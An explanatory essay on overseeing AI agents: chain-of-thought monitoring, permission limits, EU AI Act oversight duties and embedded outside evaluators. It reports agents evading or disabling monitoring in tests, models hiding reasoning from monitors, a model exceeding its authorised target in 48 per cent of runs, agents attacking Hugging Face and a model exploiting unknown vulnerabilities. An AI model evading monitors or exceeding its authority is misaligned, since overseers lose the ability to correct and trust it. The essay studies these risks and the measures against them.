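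Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes tended to become more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, using a reviewer model from another company will become less useful. Training a critic to oppose the system, as in debate, rewards it for finding faults but can't supply knowledge that both models lack. Other kinds of checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, are less likely to share a language model's errors.

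People can also test a reviewer by planting known faults, as they would with a human overseer. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes work OpenAI published in October 2026, in which it tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some where agents tried to evade or disable the monitoring. Such tests can only include kinds of failure that people have already seen or thought of.

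### Monitoring the chain of thought

An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or hiding a mistake. The deletion looks the same either way, but the agent's written reasoning may show why it is deleting the file, possibly before it acts.

Korbak and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) why a model's written reasoning might be informative. A model has to write down intermediate results when a task needs more steps that build on one another than its layers allow. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out in one pass, part of it should appear in the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to, so a monitor can rely less on seeing it there.

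Korbak and colleagues describe reading a model's written reasoning as a fragile opportunity for oversight. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Long training that rewards only final results could make the reasoning harder to read. Future models might also pass lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words.

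There is already some evidence that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. The company said this was because Astra controls its written reasoning better on simpler tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need.

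This fits Korbak and colleagues' account, since the reasoning a model has to write down is the hardest to hide. It also suggests that monitoring will protect less as models learn to do more in each pass. Monitoring protects least against harm that takes little thought, such as a careless deletion.

Few people will read these chains of reasoning, because they can run to thousands of words. OpenAI therefore uses automated classifiers, which check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while tasks that developers run through OpenAI's programming interface simply stop. OpenAI says these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work and can't replace training models to stay within their authority.

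### Limits set in advance

People can restrict what a program is able to do even when they can't predict what it will do. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that prepares a company's accounts needs to read invoices but not to send money.

Limiting how fast an agent can act also limits the damage it can do. If an agent can spend at most £2,000 a day and someone reliably checks its spending every week, it can waste no more than £14,000 before anyone notices. This holds however capable the agent is, and the person checking doesn't need to follow its reasoning.

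Dangerous combinations of permissions are harder to foresee. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. The software around the model also has to enforce the limits, because models don't always respect them. OpenAI built a test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI, which makes both models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards and that Astra never did.

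Withholding a system from the public removes many risks, but its developer may still use it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's own, not a customer's. When a developer decides not to release a model, its own use of the model therefore needs limits too.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret and override that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

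These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. A requirement for human oversight can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer for its failures. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes.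 The public would review the agency's case before it could adopt the system.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about American states that require human review. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and were then less able to spot even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly.

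Green's argument is convincing where human review is the main reason for allowing a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. It doesn't show that human involvement is worthless, because a person who can't improve the average decision may still hear an appeal or consider circumstances that the system had no information about. Green rightly proposes that whoever wants to rely on human oversight should have to show that it works.

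The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, is a practical way to start gathering that evidence. It divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight happens case by case, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient's scan. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, and can lead developers to retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

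For each layer, an organisation has to ask whether overseers have the right information and can notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. It also has to ask whether they have the authority and skill to act, and whether a useful intervention is available at that moment. The organisation records its answers in a template, which Gaube and colleagues tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

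These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that it reduces harm. An agency could also fill it in as a formality, which would create the kind of false reassurance Green describes. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. In such cases, the organisation would have to write on the form that nobody can do the job, and then rely on limits or not use the system.

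### Can anyone control a superhuman system?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks no such form of oversight will work for systems far more capable than people. He brings together several arguments in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). Any verifier, human or machine, would itself need verifying, and so on without end. A person who could always predict a smarter system's decisions would have to be as smart as the system. Complete obedience is impossible because a system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not.

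These arguments show that perfect verification and control are impossible, but people don't usually need perfection. Mathematicians accept that every verifier needs its own verifier, and stop at a checker small enough for many people to examine. An amateur can't predict a chess program's moves but can be sure it won't send email if it has no connection to the internet. A system that can't follow one paradoxical order may still follow all the useful ones.

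Yampolskiy's practical concern that a sufficiently capable system may find holes its designers missed is harder to answer, because limits are themselves software. During one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The safeguards that contain today's models may therefore fail against later ones, and nobody has shown that they will hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that engineers already control powerful systems with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access, and they predict that much human work will shift to controlling AI. Their argument depends on AI spreading slowly enough for institutions to adjust. The software company that He and colleagues studied adapted quickly to its surge in output, but partly by having people review a smaller share of it.

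### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators control what they write and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them report disagreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

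People who can't check everything themselves can rely on independent evaluators with inside access, which Anthropic began granting in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

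In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security specialist objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them. He argued that six evaluators, like any auditors who can't read everything, will see only a sample of the work.

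METR's separate review at Anthropic, which had already begun in August, shows both the value and the limits of such access. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

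METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have formed that judgment without internal data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others speed up too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

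OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks are narrower:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
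| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

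Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also object that assessors can't see the company's internal messages and can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The criticism seems justified when judged against the September promise, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without asking first.

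### Slowing down

Evaluation takes time, and so does building the monitors and limits that evaluators are supposed to examine. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development on the same day in September. METR's figures for October show no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, although a month was too short to see much.

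On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training the model. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue.

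Six weeks is short compared with the acceleration METR measured. A company working at twice its earlier pace would still make as much progress in a year as it once made in 92 weeks, even if it stopped completely for six weeks. The delay will help oversight only if the transferred staff use it to build checks that work. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January.

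He also argues that only a law can make every company comply. His proposals for American legislation include risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, and mandatory outside testing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed people.

For now, the main American commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have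 an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by then.
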